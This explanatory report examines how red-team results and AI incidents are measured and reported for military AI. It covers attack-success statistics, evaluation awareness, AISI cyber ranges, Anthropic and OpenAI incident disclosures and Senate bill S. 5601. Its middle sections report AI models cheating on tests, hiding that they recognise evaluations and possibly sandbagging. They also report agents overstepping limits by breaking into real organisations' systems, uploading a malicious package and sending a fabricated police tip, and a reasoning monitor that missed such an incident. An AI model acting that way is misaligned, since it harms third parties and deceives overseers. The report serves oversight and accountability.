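If one aerial scene in 100,000 made the assistant propose a protected site as a target, a team that tried 3,000 random scenes would have a 97 per cent chance of missing the flaw. The team could then truthfully report a failure rate below 0.1 per cent. But an enemy who found the scene could recreate it every day and trigger the flaw each time. The reported rate would be correct for random scenes, but it would not measure the danger to people at the site from an enemy who chooses the scene.

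Each refusal also gives an attacker a hint about what to try next, so the attempts aren't independent and the chance of success rises as they go on. For this sort of threat, it makes more sense to report not a percentage but how long people with stated skills and access needed to find a way through that worked repeatedly. AISI's change from minutes to hours is a measure of this kind. But if the first attacker publishes the method, the second may need no time at all. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that AISI also found some way past the safeguards of every system it had tested. Models have changed a great deal since that report, but a ministry would be rash to assume that a determined enemy will never get through.

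Navaie argues that safety researchers learn less from a 99.9 per cent score than from the 0.1 per cent of cases that failed. The auditor of the targeting assistant should therefore spend more time on the eleven successful attempts than on the other 1,989. If all eleven involved the same type of building, the assistant probably has one flaw that an enemy could use at will. If they have nothing in common, the flaw may be harder to exploit but harder to repair.

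The supplier said that it had changed the software so that the same attacks now fail. If it reran the original 2,000 attempts and none succeeded, it could not use the rule of three to claim an upper bound of 0.15 per cent on the attack success rate, because it repaired the software against those attempts. Only new attempts would show whether the repair fixed the underlying weakness or just the eleven examples.

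### When the judge makes mistakes

A lawyer could read 2,000 proposals and decide which of them broke the rules. Larger test campaigns usually rely on a program, often another language model, and it will make mistakes in both directions. Its sensitivity is the share of real successes that it flags. Its specificity is the share of failed attempts that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate is the sum of the successes it catches and the false alarms it raises:

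observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 8 per cent of attempts, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. The true success rate is then (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5 per cent. In 1,000 attempts, about 35 succeed and the judge catches 32 of them, but it also flags 48 of the 965 that fail. Three in five of its flags are false alarms, because failed attempts are so much more common than successful ones that even a small error rate on them produces many false flags.

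The correction is also very sensitive to the specificity. A specificity of 0.93 would give a true rate of 1.2 per cent, and 0.97 would give 5.7 per cent. Testers have to estimate the specificity by having people label a sample of attempts. If they looked at 200 failed attempts and found that the judge had wrongly flagged ten, they would report a specificity of 0.95, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.91 to 0.98. The corrected rate could then be anything from zero to about 6 per cent. A developer that publishes "3.5 per cent after correction" without the size of the labelled sample leaves out most of the uncertainty.

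The supplier's 0.55 per cent can't have come straight from such a judge, which would have flagged about 5 per cent of attempts even if none had worked. Presumably somebody reviewed the flagged cases by hand, which would remove the false alarms but not recover the successes that the judge missed. If the judge caught only half of the successes, the true rate is 1.1 per cent. The auditor would need to read a large random sample of the attempts marked as failures, because 200 of them would contain only about one of the eleven missed successes.

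AISI takes this approach with the automated monitor it uses to spot models that cheat in its tests. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives, then ran it on cases of cheating that people had already identified, to estimate how many it misses. AISI still treats the resulting counts as lower bounds, so readers know that the true numbers are probably higher.

A model can cheat to get a high score without doing the task, and a judge given only the final score would count this as a success. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of cases and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent.

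### Second teams, hidden tests and retests

A second team can rerun the first team's attacks or devise its own. Rerunning them checks whether the first team recorded its results accurately. Only new attacks can test the conclusion that few ways to get past the system's safeguards remain. The second team should devise these attacks from the same written conditions, without seeing what the first team tried.

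In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body, examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities, although OpenAI had tested the product itself. CAISI first thought the product's other defences made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but on further analysis it found a way to combine them with a different kind of weakness. The combined attack worked about half the time. Under some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent was using.

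Rival developers can also serve as second teams. In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in a joint exercise. Anthropic explained that companies do much of their alignment testing internally and publish it late or not at all, which allows blind spots to develop. A competitor has little reason to overlook a fault, although two companies testing each other may both prefer to soften their criticism.

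Comparing the two teams' findings also gives a rough estimate of how many faults both of them missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing how many fish in the next catch have marks. If the first team found 11 distinct faults in the assistant and the second found 10, with 5 found by both, the estimated total is 11 × 10 / 5 = 22. The teams have found 16 of those, so about six remain. If they had only one fault in common, the estimate would be 110, and the ministry should conclude that the teams had missed most of the faults. The method assumes that all faults are equally easy to find. Because some are harder, and both teams tend to miss those, the estimate is usually too low.

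Independent replication seems to be rare even among AI safety researchers. Navaie coded ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, third-party audit or outside red-team study of its main claim. With none in ten, the true share could be as high as 30 per cent by the rule of three, or 27.8 per cent by Navaie's slightly different formula. Navaie coded the papers alone, so nobody has yet replicated the finding, but a larger study with a second coder is under way.

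Auditors need secret tests so that developers can't train on them, but even these become less reliable with use. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of offensive cyber skills, but 39 per cent on a newer version that uses vulnerabilities from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The model may have seen the older material in training, or the new vulnerabilities may be harder. If a model had memorised a test of its guardrails, they would look stronger than they are. Even if nobody leaks a secret test, a developer learns a little about its contents each time it receives a score, adjusts the model and tries again. Testers can slow this down by holding some attacks back for a final check and replacing the rest regularly.

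A new version of a model needs a new test even if it keeps the old name. In April 2026, AISI ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview ten times on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, and reported that the model completed it three times. A month later, a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) completed it in six of ten attempts. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The change from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally capable models would differ by that much about a quarter of the time. The first successes on the second simulation make a real improvement more likely.

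The retest that takes the least work is to run the old attempts on both versions of the model and examine only those whose outcome has changed. This quickly shows whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability, but finding new ones takes new attempts. In *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, the Federation of American Scientists urged the Pentagon to run benchmarks throughout a model's life and to red-team it before deployment. Regular testing of this kind is hard to avoid if new models are to reach users within 30 days of release, because the results for one model will soon apply to a model that nobody uses.

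### The Pentagon's crowdsourced pilot

Small expert teams can examine a few weaknesses in depth, but they may know little about the work the system will do. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office sponsored a crowdsourced red-teaming pilot, run by the technology non-profit Humane Intelligence, in which people who knew the work tested chatbots for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three large language models in two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice, according to the Department of Defense's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025). They produced more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases.

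Coverage soon dropped the word "potential". MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*, for example, presented the findings as vulnerabilities. Some may have been duplicates, trivial faults or misunderstandings. Calculating an attack success rate would also require knowing how many attempts the participants made. The total comes to about four findings per participant, which could mean that the models failed constantly or that 200 people worked hard for several days. It therefore doesn't show that these models were worse than the targeting assistant, against which eleven attempts succeeded.

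The pilot's main strength was its choice of testers. A doctor can see when a summary of a patient's notes leaves out a crucial fact, but a security specialist may miss the omission. The Pentagon also plans to turn the results into repeatable test datasets for judging later models and services, as Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. Those datasets could stay useful longer than the findings about three models that are now old, if the department keeps the datasets from the companies it is testing.

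A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2025) that the pilot was "complementary" to the department's efforts to speed up adoption of generative AI. Because the sponsor wants faster adoption, it is not a neutral judge of what the 800 findings mean, although it did publish a number that could reflect badly on the technology. The participants were trying out prospective uses, so the pilot could not show what happens when a tired medic relies on a summary during a real emergency. Realistic field testing is needed to examine that.

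### Faults outside the model

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that most AI red-teaming looks for flaws in a model and neglects the systems and people around it. They trace the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with red pieces for the enemy. These exercises were meant to challenge a plan before anyone carried it out. They complain that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, and that many of the testers know little about law, languages or ethics.

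One proposal is to keep model tests but add a second kind of red-teaming that covers seven stages of a system's life, from the first idea to retirement. At the first stage, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. At the design stage, it would ask how parts might interact badly and whether users might rely on the system too much. Someone would also have to track the faults, fix them and check that the fixes cause no new ones. Without that, its proponents say, red-teaming is merely "performative".

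The targeting assistant shows why the complaint matters. Suppose the model is as good as the supplier says, but 3 per cent of the clinics in the area are missing from the list of protected sites that the brigade loaded last month. If the assistant proposes one of those clinics as a target, it is working as designed. Testers could miss this fault however long they attack the model, but a clerk might find it in an afternoon by comparing the list with a current map.

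Majumdar and colleagues base their argument on systems theory and experience in cybersecurity. They don't measure how many additional serious faults a broader exercise would find. Their approach is also harder to verify, because a second team can repeat 2,000 attempts under the same conditions and compare the rates, but it can't repeat a discussion about whether a brigade needs the assistant. Suppliers therefore have a practical reason to prefer model tests, which are cheaper and produce a number. A buyer who receives only that number should assume that nobody has looked at the list of clinics.

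### Models that recognise tests

A red-team result is useful only if the system behaves in the test roughly as it would in operation. Language models increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning they recognise when they may be under test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) covers tests of models before release. In 96 per cent of runs in one of these tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

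A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without concluding that it is, or without changing its behaviour. Testers could check by comparing the runs in which the model considered this possibility with those in which it did not. But if it did so in 96 per cent of runs, they have very few of the others to use for comparison.

Models can behave worse in a test than in real use, though the usual worry is the reverse. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, whose study OpenAI draws on, tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised logs of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. The models wrote that they were under evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test runs, against 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real cases. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan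 cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

The difference seems to come from what the models guessed the test was about. They succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8 per cent of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the result means that an auditor can't just add a safety margin in one direction. OpenAI accepts in *How we measure alignment* (2026) that evaluation awareness can make a test overestimate or underestimate misbehaviour.

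Testers may also fail to notice that a model knows it is being tested. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*. Its predecessor identified 72 per cent of evaluations and disclosed that it knew in 11 per cent of interactions. Anyone who searched the transcripts for phrases such as "this looks like a test" would have concluded that the problem was small and shrinking. Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that a model could deliberately underperform ("sandbag") in a test of dangerous abilities, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*.

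One remedy is to make the test more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes how to estimate before release how often a model will misbehave in real use by simulating deployment. Models showed evaluation awareness about as often in these simulations as in real use, unlike in traditional tests. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between models, the simulation gave a better estimate than the previous model's record in 8 of 11 cases, and a better estimate than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases. These samples are small, and 8 out of 11 is compatible with a true share of 39 to 94 per cent.

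Tests are also hard to keep realistic. Newer models are better at detecting invented data and inconsistent tool outputs, and OpenAI warns that a setting realistic enough for one generation may not be for the next. For a military system, the best material for building tests would be the ministry's own records of how soldiers use it. A simple image recogniser on a drone, by contrast, cannot detect that it is being tested, although it can still do well on test images that look nothing like the battlefield.

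### Reading a perfect score

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an apparently clear result. It had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and had expected no model released in 2026 to defeat it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed, after an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never succeeded. Mathur reports these counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

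Chance leaves little room for doubt here. With 12 successes and no failures, the true success rate under these conditions is at least 78 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence. The conditions were unusual, though, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main ones:

- AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so the result is evidence of what the models can do and not of how often the released versions would agree to do it.
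- The network had automated protection on its machines but no defenders, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond.
- One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the security updates issued from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or old equipment.
- A setup error let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first.

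The setup error is the most instructive of these because it affected every successful run in the same way. The test was meant to begin outside the network, but it began from what AISI called "a position of assumed compromise", although the models still had no login details. More runs would have narrowed the interval around the result, but they would still have measured performance from the wrong starting point. The error weakens the perfect score more than the comparison between models. GPT-5.6 Sol probably had the same head start, and if it did, the newer models' advantage over it is real.

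Setup errors can also make a model look weaker than it is. AISI once ran a cyber test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve. A tester who looked only at the score would have attributed the model's failure to a lack of skill.

Other conditions in Zero Energy probably held the models back. AISI regards the results as a minimum and noted that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved them, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, so a larger budget would not be hard to afford. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation or evade a capable security team. He also said that many real networks may be less secure than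 the simulated one, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

The safeguards were off during the test, which matters a great deal to a company worried about criminals using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra. It matters much less to a defence ministry that wants a version with fewer safeguards for its own use, because the test came closer to the system it would run. The score of 12 out of 12 doesn't show either of them how the models would do against defenders who respond to an attack. AISI plans to strengthen the isolation of the next version of the network and to start some runs outside it and others inside. Varying the starting point should at least let it measure how well models get in separately from how well they move around afterwards.

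## How red-team findings and incidents are reported

Hardly anyone who relies on a red-team result sees the logs behind it. Ministers, commanders and members of defence committees read summaries instead, often based on earlier summaries.

### From the tester's log to the public

Suppose a tester finds that the invented targeting assistant proposes a hospital as a target when tarpaulins cover part of its roof. The tester's log will be more complete than any later document, because it contains the images, the settings, the version number and nineteen variations that didn't produce the error.

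The tester writes this up for the developer as one entry in a list, usually leaving out the failed variations and any hunches about related weaknesses. Someone at the developer then rates how serious the fault is. An engineer who sees only an odd roof will rate the fault lower than one who realises that hospitals have tarpaulins on their roofs after shelling.

The ministry gets a shorter document, which may say only that the company "identified and addressed eleven issues". "Addressed" could mean that the company repaired the fault, put a warning in the manual or decided to leave it as it was. When the legislature asks, the ministry may answer that the assistant met its test requirements and leave the details to a classified annex. The public learns even less, particularly since the Pentagon withdrew its public test reports. When figures are published, people tend to repeat them without their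 qualifications, as happened with the count from the military medicine pilot.

Even when nobody lies, red-team findings can lose the details needed to check them as they pass from one report to the next. Each writer leaves out what the next reader doesn't seem to need, and these details are cut early because they are long, technical and often secret.

### What a checkable report contains

A cleared outsider needs enough detail to repeat the work and see what is missing. The report should contain at least the following.

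| Contents | What the outsider can do with them |
|---|---|
| Version, settings and loaded data, such as the list of protected sites | Compare the tested system with the one the brigade runs |
| Who the testers were, who paid them and who chose the tests | Judge how independent they were |
| Logs of every round of testing, including abandoned rounds | Recalculate the success rate and look for gaps |
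| The definition of success and the judge's error rates | Rescore a sample of attempts |
| Steps to reproduce each successful attack | Repeat the attacks |
| What the developer changed, with results of old and new attacks afterwards | Find out whether the repair works beyond the original examples |
| Each remaining fault, and the official who accepted it | Ask that official why |
| Planned tests that nobody ran, and any evidence the developer withheld | See where the evidence stops |

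The public version can omit the images, the attack steps and the logs. For the invented assistant, it might read:

> Six of the supplier's staff, none of whom had built the assistant, tried 2,000 times between March and May to make version 3.2 propose a protected site, and succeeded 11 times. After the supplier changed the software, a team the ministry chose made 500 new attempts, two of which succeeded. The ministry's head of targeting accepted the remaining risk on 3 July. The brigade now runs version 3.4, which nobody has tested. An assessor with no stake in the purchase has read the full report and considers this summary fair.

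The sentence about version 3.4 would embarrass the ministry, but an enemy would learn nothing from it about tarpaulins. If a serious fault were easy to find and not yet fixed, the ministry could reasonably withhold the summary until the repair, as long as it set a publication date.

### Who decides what comes out

A report can be misleading even if every line in it is accurate. If a supplier tries eight kinds of attack and publishes only the five that its assistant resisted, readers can't tell that the other results are missing. Medical researchers deal with this problem by registering trials in advance. A supplier could similarly give the buyer its test plan before testing starts, so that the buyer could see if any results were missing.

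The right to publish matters as much as the choice of tests. Anthropic is setting up three levels of outside evaluator, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Evaluators at the lowest level, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval.

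METR is so far the only evaluator at the top level. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the aim is to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. The company can still ask METR to remove a few kinds of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly what kind of information it removed and whether it agreed. These terms are good for a civilian product, but for a military one the exception for customer data could cover nearly everything about how soldiers use the model.

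METR (2025) found the redactions in an Anthropic report on sabotage risk justified on balance and accurately marked, but METR has also used its freedom to criticise. When Anthropic argued in February 2026 that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development, METR (2026) concluded that the company's report did not adequately support this. METR published its original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences.

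### What developers promise in their safety frameworks

A developer has less room to choose what it reports if it has already specified what it will test and what result would make it stop. Twelve AI companies have published safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks from their models. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 company-criterion pairs, so others can check their judgements.

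Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best commitment among the twelve on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, which means that much of the shortfall comes from lacking practices that at least one competitor already promises. The median was 21 per cent on risk treatment, which covers safeguards and whether companies keep verifying that they work.

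The twelve companies scored poorly on checks on their own decisions. Seven scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Stelling and colleagues describe independent oversight as largely absent and conclude that outsiders have little basis for judging whether the companies' practices are adequate.

The frameworks' vague wording makes them hard to use against a company. Most companies say they "may consider" major steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate". All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would tolerate. If a company sets no limit, no red-team result can show that it broke its policy. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

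These scores are for documents, so a company with a poor framework may still test its models well. The scoring also involved judgement, and the frameworks may have changed since December 2025. The larger limitation for a defence buyer is that the frameworks concentrate on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, so even a perfect one might have no bearing on whether a targeting assistant recognises a damaged hospital.

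### Anthropic's disclosures in 2026

Anthropic began searching its records for break-ins on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the one at Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in 141,006 test runs. In these incidents, Claude was trying to retrieve hidden information from a fictional company's network and had been told it had no internet access. A misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open, and Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

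In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, the public library most programmers use to install Python code. Fifteen real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used stolen credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that happened to have the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.

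Anthropic identified the three incidents on July 24, notified the organisations on July 27 and published its account on July 30. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the incidents, which might never have been discovered without the company's own search.

The report was quick, but later tests did not support parts of it. In July the company called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that its targets were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with different evidence. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The company accepted that it should not have made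 such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

The July account also included the hopeful detail that the newest of the three models stopped its attack once it identified the target as real. That was accurate, but when the researchers reran the model, it continued the attack in most runs.

Even the number of incidents was wrong, because the first search relied on an AI agent that missed a set of transcripts of runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while assembling material for METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The prospect of an outside investigation therefore led to a correction before METR published anything.

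The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. This search was far more thorough than the first, but it relied on Claude to judge Claude's behaviour. In a separate experiment, monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. The larger scan did find that incident, but somebody should still repeat it with a different company's model.

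Anthropic also tested its fixes. In a simulated version of the task, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. New monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. But the company ran these tests itself, on scenarios modelled on incidents it already understood.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed further cases, which it considered much less severe, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted real forms, exploited a server flaw and worked around data restrictions. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations, partly at their request, and gave less detail to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

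One recipient, the Philadelphia police department, published its own account of a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent it on July 18. The department confirmed that its filters had marked the tip as spam and that it found no sign of unauthorised access, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. It also called the two-month delay before Anthropic found and reported the tip "unacceptable". The White House, too, described the cases more harshly than Anthropic did, though both descriptions could be accurate. Anthropic stressed that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", while a White House statement referred to "unauthorised and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, as quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

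### What an outsider could confirm

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can read it and decide whether the model seemed to know where it was. PyPI can check the upload against its records, and the affected organisations can check their logs, although the public doesn't know who most of them are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK's AISI independently reported another incident with Mythos 5, from a test in which AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

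The public cannot confirm that only four break-ins occurred in Anthropic's own tests, because that would require searching the transcripts. METR is the outside body with permission to search them. Its agreement with Anthropic ran for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. Anthropic employees may also share confidential information with METR. METR appears to have published no report on the break-ins by December 5.

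The inquiry at OpenAI suggests how much such a report could add. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state which dates they covered and say that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. OpenAI had originally planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises. It invited them back after they questioned how it had compiled the data, and again after they pointed out that the data was incomplete (METR, 2026). They found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face directly, rather than the one or two previously believed, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). They might have missed much of this if they had accepted the first dataset.

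Late discovery can also mislead careful outside reviewers. In a March review of the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but said its confidence rested partly on the model's weeks of public use without major incidents. Nobody knew then that an early version of the model had already carried out the January break-in. That happened in a test with the safeguards off, not in public use, so it doesn't refute METR's reasoning, but METR would surely have wanted to know about it.

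### Senate bill S. 5601

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed these incidents voluntarily. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, want to require the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers to report such incidents to it. On September 29, they introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026.

The bill would cover only contractors that meet two conditions, according to The Vanguard USA. The contractor must have, or be seeking, Pentagon contracts worth at least $100 million in total for AI systems or services that use them. It must also either have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, counting affiliated companies, or use a model from a company that did. The bill would therefore cover a large contractor that builds on another company's frontier model. It would not cover the invented supplier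 if its contracts came to $20 million, or a drone maker of any size that trained its own image recogniser cheaply.

The Secretary of Defense would have 180 days after enactment to issue the detailed regulations. Contractors would then report how they vet staff, control access to model weights, secure their supply chains and prevent theft or tampering. They would also report known or suspected security incidents. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds that the list includes past evasions of safeguards, unprompted autonomous actions and other "concerning" behaviour by models, which could bring in some red-team findings. Contractors would submit this information with their bids. Further deadlines would apply afterwards:

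| Event | Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Incident with an acute national security risk, such as theft of model weights | Contractor tells the Pentagon | 72 hours after discovery |
| Material vulnerability or worrying conduct by a model | Contractor tells the Pentagon | Seven days after discovering that it is material |
| Secretary receives a 72-hour notice | Secretary tells the Senate and House Armed Services committees | Seven days |
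| Information is already on file | Contractor certifies that it is still accurate and complete | At least every 90 days |

S. 5601 is mainly about spies and disloyal employees. In an October letter to the Pentagon, Banks cited a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The bill is stricter than a June House proposal, Jackson's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which proposed only guidance and specified that contractors need not adopt any of it. The Senate bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee, and there is no sign of further action by December 5.

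### Whether reporting amounts to verification

The deadlines run from discovery, so they don't apply to incidents that nobody has discovered. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in, and its deadline under S. 5601 would have fallen some days after that. Neither published account of the bill mentions a duty to search for incidents. A contractor that kept poor logs and never reviewed them would have less to report than one that scanned 481 million transcripts, and so might look safer.

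The contractor also has a large say in which incidents count as material. Anthropic discovered the false homicide tip on September 28 and told the White House about the batch of cases on October 9, eleven days later. That delay would have broken a seven-day rule only if the company had considered the matter material, and it thought the impact was minimal. The regulations could define "material" more tightly, but the company would still be the first to apply the definition.

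Recertifying every 90 days is still a first-party check, because the contractor is repeating its own statement. It would be useful, though, because an executive who has to sign has a reason to ask questions first, especially if a false certificate could lead to prosecution. An investigator could also later compare the dated statement with the logs. The statement becomes verified only when someone other than the contractor makes that comparison.

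The Pentagon could do so if it had the staff and wanted to, but accounts of the bill mention reports and certificates, not inspections. Outside testers may struggle to take its place. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models, said in November that these testers lack the capacity and security clearances, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

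People affected by an incident can check some claims without anyone's permission, as the Philadelphia police did with their own records. The Trump administration said in October that it now requires AI companies to notify affected parties, which should make such checks more common. For an incident on a classified network, though, the affected party would often be the Pentagon. The Armed Services committees would at least learn of the gravest cases through notices under S. 5601, within seven days after the Secretary does. They would probably not hear about a case like the hospital with tarpaulins on its roof, because it involves a fault in the product and no spy, theft or break-in.

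## Checking guardrails on classified networks

Misuse that nobody reports may still leave a record. An outsider's chance of checking a guardrail on a classified network depends on what records exist and who may read them.

### What each guardrail stops and records

Suppliers usually combine several guardrails, and some of them cannot stop anything by themselves.

| Guardrail | What it prevents | Trace it leaves | Who can see the trace |
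|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | Nothing directly; it gives the supplier grounds to object or leave | The signed text and its amendments | The parties, and others only if the parties publish it |
| Usage policy | Nothing directly; it tells users what the supplier forbids | The dated policy and the customer's acceptance | Often everyone, unless the customer has a private version |
| Trained refusals | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden | A refusal in the conversation log | The user, and whoever holds the log |
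| Classifiers | Prompts or answers that resemble forbidden ones, if the classifier can block as well as flag | A score or flag | Whoever receives the scores |
| Cloud-only deployment | Running the model on a drone or a disconnected laptop | Server and connection records | The cloud host and the network's administrators |
| Cleared company staff | Misuse that they notice and can persuade someone to stop | Notes and reports, often classified | Officials and colleagues with the right clearance |
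| Logs | Nothing at the time, though they may deter misuse | Prompts, answers, users and times | The network's owner, and anyone it admits |

A contract term or usage policy works only if somebody finds out about a breach. On the first day of the Iran war, a US airstrike killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in that strike, Amodei did not know, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). The company had no logs it could have used to find out.

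Trained refusals depend on the information in the request. An analyst might upload a month of vehicle sightings and ask which cars stopped at one address more than twice. This is ordinary intelligence work if the address is a militia's warehouse abroad, but forbidden surveillance if it is a campaign office in Ohio. The wording could be identical in both cases, so the model, or a classifier that reads the same text, may be unable to distinguish them.

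Company staff who work alongside the users can supply some of the missing context. Contract papers obtained by The Intercept allow OpenAI to send engineers to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each region. An engineer there would know far more about what the analysts were doing than a classifier could detect. But the engineer's main job is to make the system useful to the analysts. If something looked wrong, secrecy rules would bar the engineer from telling the public, and perhaps from telling OpenAI managers who lacked the right clearance. The engineer would have to complain to cleared officials, some of whom may have approved the use.

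### Matching the deployed system to the tested one

If a cleared team tests the guardrails on the invented supplier's targeting assistant and finds that they work, the team still has to establish that the brigade uses the same system.

A simple check can show whether the model's weights on the classified network are the ones the testers examined. The testers calculate a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters even one number in the file. Later, someone with clearance calculates the hash of the file on the classified network. If the two strings match, the weights are the same. The hash reveals nothing useful about the model, so the supplier could even publish it. The testers do need someone they trust to run the calculation on the right machine, because a hash merely reported by the supplier or the ministry would itself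 need verifying.

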